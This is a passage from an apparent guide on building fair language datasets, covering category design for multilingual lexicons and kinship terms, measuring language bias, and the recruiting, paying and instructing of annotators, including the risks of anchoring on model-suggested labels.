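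After any change, the builder must remeasure removal rates for every group, because exempting one kind of site may let in abuse of another group. She should then record the filter's version and threshold, the removal rates before and after, what the readers found, and why she kept or rejected each change. Stranisci and Hardmeier found, however, that most developers no longer release their filtering code or results, and the report on Google's Gemma describes its filtering in a few general phrases about heuristics and classifiers. Someone who suspected that Gemma's filters had removed her community's writing could not tell from the report which words or thresholds to question.

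## Designing categories that can express what people mean

Texts in a dataset usually have to be sorted into categories. Suppose a benefits office in the 1970s had made a dataset of people's reasons for leaving their jobs, with the labels "illness", "family", "pay" and "personal". A clerk reading Carmita Wood's claim would probably have chosen "personal", because nobody had yet named sexual harassment and so there was no better label. Anyone who counted the labels would have learned nothing about how men were treating women at work, however many women the dataset included. The dataset would have repeated the hermeneutical injustice Wood had already suffered. If the office had kept the same labels for another ten years, it would have committed contributory injustice, because by then women had the term and the office would have been ignoring it.

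A lexicon, which lists a language's words with their meanings, can fail in the same way. Multilingual lexicons connect words that mean the same thing in different languages, and developers use them to build and test translation systems. If the lexicon has no place for a word's meaning, its users cannot connect that word to words in other languages, or they connect it to the wrong ones.

### Rice

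*Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a popular multilingual lexicon that connects other languages through the meanings of English words. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for uncooked and cooked rice, and Japanese also has one for raw brown rice. The lexicon loses the shared distinction between uncooked and cooked rice only because it attaches all these words to the English word "rice", which covers every one of them. Someone who looks up the Japanese for *mchele*, the Swahili word for uncooked rice, also gets the words for cooked and brown rice, and cannot tell which is right.

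Adding a thousand more Swahili words would not help if each also had to attach to an English meaning. The lexicon would become more diverse only in the sense that Tsing calls scalable.

Translation systems make similar mistakes. Bella and colleagues found that one of them turned "This rice is tasty" into a Swahili sentence meaning "This raw rice is tasty". Swahili has no general word for rice, so the system had to use a more specific one, and it used the word for raw rice. Systems that translate from French to Italian by way of English can also change a person's sex. French and Italian distinguish male from female cousins, but English does not, and a French sentence about a female cousin who married a tall man became an Italian sentence about a male cousin.

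English words can also lack equivalents in other languages. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google Translate and ChatGPT translated a warning against giving a child cider as an Arabic warning against apple juice, because Arabic has no word for cider.

### The elder brother who is three years younger

Languages differ especially widely in their words for relatives. Northern Sami, spoken in northern Scandinavia, has three words for "uncle": one each for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. A polite speaker in South India chooses among 16 words for a cousin.

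In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) used Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages on 20 December 2021. The Russian was correct, but the Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian versions all meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me", and the Korean also implied that the speaker was male. These four languages have no everyday word for a brother of unspecified age, and the system apparently chose the most frequent word in its training data.

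A human translator would have had better options. Hungarian has a common word for "sibling", which leaves out the brother's sex but adds nothing false. Mongolian has no such word, so the translator would have to infer "younger brother" from the rest of the sentence.

According to Bella and colleagues, translation tools were offering correct translations as second or third alternatives by 2024. But newer systems still have trouble with kinship terms. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five language models with downloadable weights to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts specified the relationship, for example "father's elder brother". The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72% of its messages and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, in 24%.

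Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same relationships. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from four options 91% of the time but used it in only 36% of the corresponding messages. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 78% and 24%. These gaps do not prove that the models knew the terms and failed to use them, because the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out, the scoring software may have rejected valid regional forms, and Llama lost every Korean point by never writing in Korean script. Still, someone who relied on the multiple-choice test would have greatly overestimated how often these models use the right term in a message, such as one to a grandmother.

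In Hindi, the five models together did 43 percentage points better on relatives from the father's side of the family than on matching relatives from the mother's side. GPT-OSS-120B used the word for a father's mother when the prompt asked for a mother's mother. Some of this gap could be noise, since the Tamil results differed by 9 points even though Tamil mostly uses the same words for both sides. The Hindi gap ranged from 3 points for GLM-5.1 to 90 for GPT-OSS-120B.

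### Measuring language modelling bias

Bella and colleagues use the term language modelling bias for a system's built-in tendency to represent or process some languages better than others. To measure it, they score the system on the same task in *N* languages and divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean:

b = s / m, where s = √( Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (N − 1) )

Here *xᵢ* is the score in one language and *m* is the average score across all the languages. A result of zero means the scores are identical.

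They applied this to Google Translate by reusing a test by Khishigsuren and colleagues, who had translated 50 English sentences containing kinship terms into five languages. The score is the average distance between the meaning of the word the system chose and the correct meaning, counted in steps through a hierarchy of kinship concepts. For example, "elder brother" is two steps from "younger brother", one up to "brother" and one down. The average distances were 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian.

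The mean of these figures is 0.76. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.56, and dividing that by four gives 0.14. The square root of 0.14 is about 0.37, and dividing that by 0.76 gives a bias of about 0.49.

Bella and colleagues also tested the structure of four multilingual lexicons. They compared words for 32 concepts, from six subject areas in which languages differ a lot, across nine languages: English, French, Italian, Chinese, Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Hungarian and Mongolian. The language has a word for the concept in 160 of the 288 combinations and has none in the other 128. A reference dataset records which words are equivalent, which are broader or narrower than others, and which have no translation. A lexicon's score for each language is the percentage of these relationships that its design could express, whether or not anyone has entered them.

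| Lexicon | Source of its shared meanings | Scores across the nine languages | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | English | 49–68% | 0.120 |
| IndoWordNet | Hindi | 59–76% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | No single language | 77–83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, version 2 | No single language | 86–92% | 0.023 |

English did best in the lexicon built around English, and the Indian languages did best in the one built around Hindi. This suggests that the problem is putting any one language at the centre, and that replacing English would only change which languages benefit. BabelNet has no central language, but it cannot record that a word is untranslatable. The second version of Open Multilingual Wordnet can connect broader and narrower meanings only in limited ways.

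Testing the design separately from the contents helps a builder choose a remedy. If a system translates Mongolian badly because it has seen little Mongolian, more text may fix it. If its lexicon cannot represent Mongolian meanings, somebody has to redesign the lexicon. A builder cannot tell these causes apart from the Google Translate figure, because it measures only the finished system's output.

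### What the measure misses

A system can get a bias score of zero by serving every language equally badly. Data from Khishigsuren and colleagues come close to showing this. For sentences whose kinship term has no equivalent in the target language, they reported average distances of 1.00 for Russian, 1.06 for Japanese, 1.58 for Korean, 1.31 for Hungarian and 1.33 for Mongolian. Each is worse than that language's average for all 50 sentences, but the formula gives a bias of about 0.19, less than half of the original 0.49. A company could also lower its score by making its Russian and Japanese translations worse. Builders should therefore publish each language's score beside the overall figure.

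The result also depends on whether one counts successes or mistakes. Suppose a system translates 99% of sentences correctly into one language and 98% into another. The bias is 0.007 when calculated from the correct sentences, but 0.47 when calculated from the mistakes (1% and 2%). The measure therefore depends on the performance metric, although Bella and colleagues describe it as independent. Google Translate's 0.49 comes from errors, so it cannot be compared with Open Multilingual Wordnet's 0.120, which comes from successes.

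Finally, a lexicon with a perfect design can still have very unequal contents, as Bella and colleagues admit of their own.

### The Universal Knowledge Core and LiveLanguage

A group at the University of Trento in Italy maintains the Universal Knowledge Core, a lexical database with a shared layer of concepts and a separate lexicon for each language. It now covers more than 2,300 languages, according to DataScientia, an organisation that supports the work. The French and Italian words for rice link to the concept "rice". Swahili *mchele* and the Japanese word for uncooked rice link to "uncooked rice", which is recorded as a kind of rice. The Swahili lexicon explicitly marks a gap for "rice" itself, which signals to a translation system that it needs a more specific word.

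Some meanings stay out of the shared layer. Raw brown rice, for example, is a local concept that belongs to the Japanese lexicon but is linked to the shared concepts above it. Khalilia and colleagues explain that a local concept can move into the shared layer once researchers find evidence that at least two languages have it.

On the test of the four lexicons, the Universal Knowledge Core has a bias of zero. This was predictable, because its designers set out to avoid the faults that the test measures, and some of the same researchers compiled the reference dataset. The Core's contents remain skewed toward major European languages, whose lexicons had over 50,000 words as of early 2024, while only 7% of all its lexicons had more than 1,000. Its shared layer also grew out of WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so it still reflects an English view of how to divide up the world. Almost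 all of the 39,000 gaps it recorded concerned kinship, so it covered very few untranslatable words for food, law or illness.

LiveLanguage is the same group's initiative for filling in the contents. Its ethics policy lets local communities set each project's goals and own the results. A local institution first specifies the goals, languages, subjects, people and tools. It then installs the tools, builds the resource, and publishes or uses it locally. Sharing the results with LiveLanguage and distributing them worldwide are optional further steps.

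A project's goals determine which categories its lexicon needs, so it matters to start with them. Bella and colleagues describe a project to teach children the minority languages of the Italian Alps, such as Ladin and Cimbrian. That project would concentrate on basic vocabulary, whereas a project to preserve local culture might record only words about food.

The policy may be weaker in practice than on paper, because it depends on who speaks for the community. LiveLanguage describes the local institution as a university or research centre and allows local researchers to represent the speakers. Táíwò's warning about elite capture applies here, since a linguistics professor in the capital may know little about how fishermen talk.

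### Who chooses the words

Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that researchers should let people govern how they know themselves and how others know them, which they call epistemic autonomy. This includes hermeneutical autonomy, a person's ability to govern the terms and concepts that she and others use to describe her experience. Researchers must therefore start from the vocabulary of the community they study and treat it as part of the knowledge they are there to learn. If they start from their own field's terms, they imply that participants are worth observing but cannot be trusted to describe their own experience.

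DeVito, a transgender woman, gives the example of a project she joined as a graduate student, which studied how Hijra people in Bangladesh use technology. Academics often describe the Hijra as a third gender, distinct from men and women, and so does the standard book on the subject, written by an American who was neither Hijra nor transgender. DeVito relied on the book. She learned only later, from South Asian trans women, that many people whom others call Hijra regard themselves as transgender women and campaign on that basis. She now regrets citing it. The team had believed it understood the culture well enough because she was transgender and her colleagues were South Asian.

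A dataset could easily make the same mistake. If a form offers "man", "woman" and "third gender", a Hijra who considers herself a trans woman can choose "woman", which hides that she is transgender, or "third gender", which contradicts how she sees herself. Replacing "third gender" with "transgender woman" would misdescribe any Hijras who consider themselves a third gender. Members of a community rarely all use the same terms, so the form needs to offer both and let people choose more than one.

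The evidence for the argument is six personal stories from two of the authors. The stories show convincingly how outsiders' categories can mislead a careful researcher, but not how often this happens or how much better the alternative works.

Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. Wood's professor would presumably have called his own conduct flirting, but that did not entitle him to stop her from calling it harassment. A builder labelling abusive posts does not have to use the abusers' preferred terms for what they do. Hermeneutical autonomy is more defensible as a claim about people's authority over their own identities and over descriptions of what others have done to them. Even then, a builder may sometimes need a different term for a particular purpose, and should record the participants' term beside it.

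### A procedure for building a schema

Suppose a health service in northern India wants to label recorded Hindi calls by who looks after a sick child, so that a nurse can phone the right person. Someone at head office drafts the labels in English: "parent", "grandmother", "grandfather", "aunt or uncle" and "other". Hindi distinguishes a father's mother (*dadi*) from a mother's mother (*nani*), and the two women may live in different villages. A nurse who sees only "grandmother" could phone the wrong one.

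The builder should collect terms before writing any labels. She can ask families in several places who looks after their children and what they call those people. If she also needs English labels, she should compare the two languages in both directions, because each may have meanings the other has no word for. Khalilia and colleagues showed native speakers a word from one language with its definition and asked them to pick an equivalent from a list of candidates in their own language or mark a gap. An expert then checked the results. For English and Arabic food terms, they found 1,532 Arabic meanings with no English word and 608 English meanings with no Arabic word. The usual method, translating an English list into Arabic, could have found only the 608. They also compared Indonesian with Banjarese, a regional language of Indonesia, and found 750 gaps in Banjarese and 201 in Indonesian.

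Collecting existing terms is a good remedy for contributory injustice, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody has named. The builder should also collect accounts of what happened to people and look for similar stories with different labels. She can bring participants together to discuss their experiences, since that is how Wood and her allies found their term.

Annotators need a way to say that none of the labels fits. "No equivalent", "other" with a space for text, and "I don't know" should be separate options, because otherwise missing information can be mistaken for a missing word. Khishigsuren and colleagues' software made this mistake with Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers. It inferred from a missing entry that Hungarian had no word for "grandparent", until native speakers pointed out that it has one.

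Speakers also need a rule for what counts as a gap, since any language can express almost anything in enough words. Khishigsuren and colleagues accepted fixed phrases such as "elder brother" but counted a concept as a gap if speakers could express it only by freely combining words, as in "father's elder brother". Native speakers can disagree about which phrases are fixed, so their comments are worth keeping.

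The next step is a pilot large enough to include uncommon cases. If 1% of the calls concern a great-aunt, a random pilot of 200 calls has a 13% chance of including none (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 500 calls, the chance falls below 1%. The builder should read everything annotators write under "other", but a low rate of "other" does not prove that the schema works. Typing takes longer than clicking, so an annotator in a hurry may choose the closest label instead.

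A better check is to have one Hindi speaker label 50 calls, then ask another, who sees only the labels and definitions, which relative each caller meant. If the second speaker often can't tell which grandmother a caller meant, the schema has lost a distinction that matters.

Participants must also be able to correct definitions, because experts get them wrong. In a paper about respecting linguistic diversity, Bella and colleagues explain the Māori word *teina* as an elder brother when a man says it and an elder sister when a woman does. But Te Aka Māori Dictionary defines *teina* as a man's younger brother or a woman's younger sister, and gives *tuakana* as the word for an elder one. A Māori speaker who had seen the draft could have corrected the mistake in a few seconds.

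Ajmani and colleagues recommend repeatedly showing participants the interpretations throughout the work, in documents or diagrams that are easy to read. A finished academic paper is a poor substitute, partly because of the jargon. For a schema, this means showing people the draft labels beside real examples, revising the labels in response, and showing them again. Annotators should have a similar part in writing the guidelines.

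Finally, the builder should link the local categories to shared ones. *Dadi* and *nani* can both be kinds of "grandmother", just as uncooked rice is a kind of rice in the Universal Knowledge Core. The nurse sees the specific label, and head office can still count all grandmothers together.

### The price of local categories

The usual objection to local categories is that they make datasets hard to compare. If every region invents its own labels, nobody can add up the results, and a developer combining ten datasets has to study ten schemas.

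Linking specific labels to broader ones solves much of this problem. Suppose one region records 900 calls about a *dadi* (paternal grandmother) and 300 about a *nani* (maternal grandmother), while another records 1,500 about a "grandmother". Head office can add the first region's counts to get 1,200 calls about grandmothers and compare the totals. But it cannot split the second region's 1,500 calls into the two groups without paying someone to listen to them again. Builders should therefore keep the finer labels and merge them only when a particular use requires it.

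The same approach works for rare categories. If only 12 of the 5,000 calls mention a great-aunt, a classifier will probably not learn to recognise such calls. The builder can merge them with a broader category for training and keep the original label in the released data.

Some concepts do not fit well under a broader shared concept. The meaning of *teina* depends on the speaker's sex as well as the relative's, so it is not a kind of brother or a kind of sister. It could go under "younger sibling", but a system that translates it into English would also need the speaker's sex. In Kaxinawa, an Amazonian language, *siu'i* refers to people whom the speaker's community already knows, and suggests that they may be related by blood. No English kinship term is a suitable broader category for it. The builder can leave such a concept unlinked and add a written explanation, although researchers must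 then omit it from some comparisons.

Reuse also suffers when the shared categories change. Khishigsuren and colleagues show that adding Mongolian, Greenlandic and Korean one at a time to a network of sibling terms requires a major reorganisation. Data labelled under the old version may then need new links. To avoid this, they planned the whole kinship network in advance, relying heavily on the anthropologist George Murdock's survey of kinship systems, and arrived at 198 concepts covering 699 languages.

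That made the network more stable, but most speakers had no say in it. For about 560 of the languages, the evidence came from Murdock's records, which described naming patterns but did not include the words themselves. Native speakers checked the entries for only ten languages. The results seem reliable, since Murdock's records agreed closely with the other evidence wherever the two overlapped (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). But DeVito also trusted a standard reference work by an outsider, so the builder should let speakers challenge the inherited categories even after others have started using them.

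She can limit the disruption by numbering each version of the schema, publishing a table that maps old labels to new ones, and making changes on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year. Urgent corrections, such as replacing a label that people find insulting, should not have to wait.

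## Recruiting, instructing and replacing annotators

A well-designed schema still needs annotators who understand the texts and feel free to report what they understand. Suppose a picture on Twitter shows teenagers making a hand sign with fingers pointing down. Most adults would see a pose, but someone from the same neighbourhood might see an insult to a rival gang. If nobody with that knowledge labels the picture, the dataset will record it as harmless, even if the builder has defined threats carefully.

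### Reading tweets from Chicago

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared annotators who had this kind of knowledge with annotators who did not. They wanted to build a system that detects aggression and loss in the posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. A local violence-prevention organisation helped them hire two African American experts, a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there. The researchers did not define aggression or loss for the experts, because they wanted to learn how the experts understood the terms. Two social work students, one African American and one white, labelled the same 1,851 tweets as the experts. The students' training included observing 20 of the Twitter users for a week and labelling 100 practice posts.

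| Label | Tweets marked by the two students | Tweets marked by the two experts | Correlation between students | Correlation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Loss | 15.9% and 15.3% | 18.6% and 11.8% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Substance use | 11.7% and 17.2% | 12.6% and 12.3% | 0.75 | 0.73 |

A manager who judged annotators by how often they agree would have preferred the students, who agreed mostly because they rarely labeled tweets as aggressive. The students disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the experts. Based on the published rates, at least one student marked about 124 tweets as aggressive, but both marked only about 18 of these. At least one expert marked roughly 435, and both marked about 190 of these.

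Hand gestures account for some of the gap. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation and that "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. Gestures did not significantly affect whether the students called a tweet aggressive, so hiring ten more students would probably not have exposed the problem. The experts also recognised a card as made in prison, and drawn faces as those of local rappers who had been killed.

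One student shared the experts' race, but neither student labeled aggression at a rate close to the experts'. Knowing what a hand sign means depends on having lived in a particular place, and a recruiter who looked only at demographic categories could easily have missed that experience.

The study involved four people, and nobody could check independently which tweets were really aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have marked more tweets because overlooking a threat could get someone they knew killed, and that the students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype. The experts also admitted to sometimes choosing the wrong label by accident. Marking more tweets as aggressive is not always safer. Patton and colleagues mention the arrest of more than 100 young black men in New York, some of them uninvolved in the crime, after a misreading of gestures on Facebook.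 A false alarm may lead only to a phone call if the system alerts outreach workers, but it could put someone in jail if the system alerts the police. Builders need to know who will act on the labels before they decide whose judgement to rely on.

Later research supports the point that experience with a subject can matter more than general training. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation. One of these, from 2025, found that people with direct experience of a subject labelled material about it more accurately than paid crowdworkers did. Motivation could explain part of the difference, because the review describes the more accurate group as volunteers. Another study found that academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts, so the experts' judgement was a poor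 substitute for asking the readers.

### Telling annotators about dialect

Few projects can find a local expert for every post, so it matters whether better instructions can help ordinary annotators. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) first examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, in both of which tweets in African American English were more likely to carry labels such as "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

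The researchers had separate groups of crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five labels in each condition. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Information given to workers | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
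|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced how offensive the workers themselves found it. The tweets were identical, so the share of posts labelled offensive in a dataset partly depends on how its builder words the task.

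Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Sap and colleagues did not have speakers of the dialect check the new labels, and a tweet can be cruel in any dialect. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The dialect labels came from the classifier that Deas and colleagues found unreliable on web pages, though it should do better on tweets because it was built from them.

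In Chicago, people who knew the community saw more aggression than outsiders did, while information about dialect led Sap's workers to see less offence. Builders therefore can't correct for annotators' unfamiliarity by making every label a little more lenient. Patton's students sometimes misunderstood "asl", which the Chicago tweeters used for "as hell". A short glossary would fix that without asking anyone to guess the author's race, and showing the rest of the conversation would help annotators recognise jokes between friends.

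### Categories that come from the client

An annotator may understand an item perfectly and still have no suitable label for it, or no way to report the problem. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid the legal minimum of 1.70 US dollars an hour. The other, in Sofia, paid refugees and migrants from the Middle East per picture. Their 24 interviews included some with managers at other annotation companies and engineers who use labelled images.

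One client asked the Sofia company to label the faces in what looked like private phone photographs. The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". Nearly all the company's annotators came from the Middle East, but the list had no Middle Eastern category, so they could not have labelled a picture of their own families accurately. The project's manager, himself an annotator, said the task was easy and nobody had asked him a question about it. The company's founder said of clients' instructions that "we usually obey everything that they say."

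Miceli and colleagues conclude that workers had come to see the clients' categories as natural. That may be right, but the founder had proposed the interviewees, and many of them spoke limited English. A refugee who tells a visiting researcher that her work is easy may believe it, or she may be protecting her job, which would make her answer a case of testimonial smothering. The client heard no objection either way, so a builder who receives no questions about a difficult schema should find out why.

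A potential client let an annotation team in Buenos Aires invent its own categories for vehicles in a video of a petrol station. The team's quality analyst tried to guess what the client would value instead of asking which distinctions made sense. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected her, and then deciding she had been wrong all along. Staff at several companies told Miceli and colleagues that quality means doing what the client expects, a definition under which an annotator who notices a flaw in the schema and acts on it has done bad work.

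However, the workers did not generally want more freedom. They had tight deadlines and found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories. They found it stressful to be asked to invent a schema without knowing what the client would use it for. Builders can reduce that stress by explaining what the schema is for, answering questions quickly and paying workers for time spent in discussion.

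Sometimes a builder is also entitled to impose categories. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Whose Ground Truth?* that a dataset may need to capture a platform's policy instead of annotators' own judgements. If a forum bans insults about disability but permits swearing, annotators have to apply that rule whether or not swearing offends them. The label should then be "breaks the forum's rules", because "offensive" would present the forum's policy as everyone's opinion.

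The problem is more serious when clients and annotators live in different societies. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators outside rich Western countries receive categories from those countries and seldom have any way to question them. The argument is theoretical and relies partly on Miceli's fieldwork, so it does not independently confirm Miceli's findings. It does suggest a simple check, which is to ask annotators how they would report a bad category.

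### Paying people to agree

Munir and colleagues examined how annotation works in 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven computing conferences. They selected these from 30,897 papers by searching for keywords, then reading titles and abstracts, and finally reading the full papers. Three researchers then looked for recurring themes. One was what they call performative alignment, in which workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own interpretation and guess what the requester wants.

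Annotators who are paid only when they match the majority have a reason to give the answer they expect from others, even if they disagree with it. Suppose a company pays ten cents for each label that matches the majority's and nothing for the rest. An annotator thinks a comment is a veiled threat, but expects an 80% chance that most of the others will call it harmless. Answering honestly would earn her two cents on average, while answering "harmless" would earn her eight. If she needs the money, she will probably answer "harmless". The dataset will then record an agreement that did not exist, and no later analysis of the labels can recover what she thought.

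Annotators have reason to fear losing pay. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. Requesters could keep the labels they had refused to pay for. Workers also spent 18 unpaid minutes on tasks such as looking for work for every hour they were paid. At six dollars per paid hour, they would earn about $4.60 per hour worked. These figures are more than a decade old, but Munir and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found 33% of the work was unpaid.

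The review is better evidence that these problems occur in many settings than of how common they are. More than half of the 346 papers came from two conferences on how people use computers and work together. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, supplied over half of the original papers but only 18 of the final ones. The search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which would have favoured authors who already shared the reviewers' concerns. Some of the review's references also need checking. For instance, it cites a paper about voice assistants to support a claim about matching tasks to workers' cognitive skills.

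Still, the incentive does not depend on how anyone selected the papers. A company that pays for agreement will get more of it, whether or not its annotators agree. Disagreement may then fall sharply after the first round of rejections, even though the posts are no easier. Annotators might also have learned the guidelines better by then, so the company should privately ask some of them to relabel a few early posts and explain their answers, with no effect on their pay.

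### Checking a machine's answers

Many projects now have a language model label each item before a person checks it. This may be faster, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it requires the annotator to work out her own answer and decide that the difference matters. When several answers are plausible, the suggestion will often seem good enough to accept.

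Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels. Using subjective tasks from two datasets, they compared annotators who saw a language model's suggestions with annotators who did not. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and annotators adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

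The researchers then evaluated language models against the assisted labels, and the models' measured performance rose. Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 70 of 100 comments. If they see its answers first and give way on half of the other 30, they will agree with it on 85. The model appears to have improved by 15 percentage points, although it has not changed. A company could repeat this every year and report steady progress while its annotators only became more used to agreeing with the model.

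More capable models will not necessarily solve this problem. If a model is usually right, annotators have good reason to trust it and may stop reading closely enough to notice the comments it gets wrong. Anchoring does little harm when there is a clear right answer and the model gives it, as when it identifies the language of a long article. The result from Schroeder and colleagues matters for judgements such as whether a remark is demeaning, where dataset builders hire annotators to learn their views.

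Human reviewers can also end up checking very few of the machine's labels. Reviewing 1,000 out of a million may be enough to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, but it could easily miss a mistake that affects only a small community. Munir and colleagues recommend giving experts from the relevant community the power to overrule automated labels. For that to work, those experts have to see the items that concern their community, which an occasional random check will rarely include.

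### Simulating a social group

Some researchers replace people with a model and ask it to answer as, for example, a deaf woman of 60. They hope this will bring in views that surveys and datasets usually miss. The position paper *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* distinguishes this from simpler uses of generated text. A builder might add every combination of common first names and surnames so that a system learns to recognise them all. That improves coverage without attributing opinions to anyone, whereas simulated survey answers attribute opinions to people who never expressed them.

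Simulated answers can misstate what a group thinks, or they can flatten it by leaving out disagreement among its members. Suppose 60 of 100 deaf people object to a phrase and 40 don't mind it. If a model generates 98 objections in 100 simulated answers, it reproduces the majority view but leaves out almost all of the minority view. If it generates only 20, it gets the majority view wrong.

The position paper has no measurements of its own, but it cites a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, whose title states that models replacing human participants "can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups". Munir and colleagues reported in 2025 that models used to judge texts consistently underestimated subtle insults that disabled people had recognised as ableist. Automated evaluations also tended to reflect the perspective of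 managers or decision-makers over that of the people harmed. Newer models may do better on these tests, so a builder should compare the answers of the model she plans to use with those of real members of the group, looking at the spread as well as the average.

Another reason to expect caricature is that demographic characteristics explain little of the variation in people's offensiveness ratings, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found. If a model's answers change dramatically when the prompt says "black" instead of "white", or "woman" instead of "man", it is probably exaggerating how much the groups differ.

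*Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* also raises a practical dilemma. A builder can only know whether simulated answers match those of a neglected group by asking the group, and she could then just use the real answers. This is a strong objection to simulating people nobody has consulted, but a weaker one when a builder has real labels from 300 people for 1,000 comments and wants a model to extend them to another 100,000, since she can test the model on labelled comments it has not seen. Even then, her annotators may change their minds about a word within a few years, and she would have to ask them again.

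The paper links simulated respondents to the prejudiced hearers in Fricker's account, because both rely on stereotypes. Pre-emptive silencing seems a closer fit, because the simulation gives the company a reason never to ask a deaf woman for her testimony, rather than a reason to disbelieve it.

### When machine labels are good enough

The case for machine labels is still strong for some tasks. Having five people label each of a million posts at ten cents a label costs $500,000. A model can do the work for much less, and it can label the whole collection instead of a small sample. This coverage can also serve epistemic justice, because a rare kind of abuse might not appear in the sample.

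Machine labelling can also spare people from reading harmful material. Labelling threats and descriptions of child abuse all day may harm annotators, and their pay rarely reflects this. A model could greatly reduce their exposure by removing the obvious cases. However, the remaining posts may be the most disturbing or confusing ones, so the company should limit how many each person reads in a day instead of assigning more of them.

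These advantages justify replacing people when the answer does not depend much on the reader's perspective and the model performs well for every group concerned. Identifying spam may qualify, and so may finding exact copies of posts that people have already judged. The builder can check the model's labels by having people read a random sample. If they find no mistakes in 300 items that the model marked as harmless, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such items is below 1%. She needs a separate sample for each relevant dialect or community.

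The case for replacing annotators with models is weaker for judging a community's jokes, insults or grief, and for languages in which models perform poorly. For those languages, Marivate's advice to build a small, carefully checked dataset makes more sense.

Cost comparisons usually leave out what annotators contribute besides labels. The Hindi speaker who sees that "grandmother" is too vague, or the Chicago resident who recognises a face in a drawing, can point out that the builder has misunderstood the task. A model might also find such problems if asked, but its answer would not show whether the community agreed. A company that replaces all its annotators will probably hear fewer complaints, but this is not evidence that its schema has improved.

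### A procedure for hiring and paying annotators

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to label 20,000 reader comments for abuse of disabled people, so that software can hold suspect comments for a moderator. The newspaper should recruit annotators with experience relevant to those comments. Disability organisations and experienced forum moderators could suggest candidates. A wheelchair user may know nothing about insults aimed at people with Tourette's syndrome, so a single category of "disabled annotators" would be too broad.

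The newspaper could pay each candidate to label and explain 20 comments. It should judge whether the explanations show that the candidate understood what the writers meant, not whether the labels match an editor's. A candidate who notices a reference that the editor missed has shown the competence the project needs. The test and the task should also work on a phone, because Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Many disabled people in richer countries may also find a phone easier to use.

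The annotators should then help write the guidelines. The newspaper can explain what the software will do and provide a draft. Everyone can then label the same 200 comments before meeting to revise the draft. The guidelines should separate "this comment breaks our rules" from "I find this comment abusive", since a reader may want to report one without the other. Munir and colleagues recommend logging annotators' judgement calls. If an annotator decides that quoting an insult to criticise it is acceptable, the log should record the decision and the reason, so that others can apply or challenge it.

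The newspaper should pay annotators by the hour, including for training, meetings and questions. "Unsure" should earn the same as any other answer. If three people label each of 20,000 comments and each label takes 30 seconds, the labeling will take 500 hours. Adding a one-minute explanation to a tenth of the labels takes another 100 hours, which at $20 an hour raises the cost from $10,000 to $12,000. The newspaper should ask for explanations of some majority labels too, because asking only dissenters would make dissent more tiring than agreement.

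No annotator should lose pay or future work for disagreeing. The newspaper still has to catch people who click at random, but it can do this without using disputed comments. It can look for people who label a 200-word comment in two seconds, or who repeatedly fail questions with an obvious answer, such as whether a comment is blank. Before dismissing anyone, a manager should ask what happened, since a screen reader or a slow connection can also cause unusual response times.

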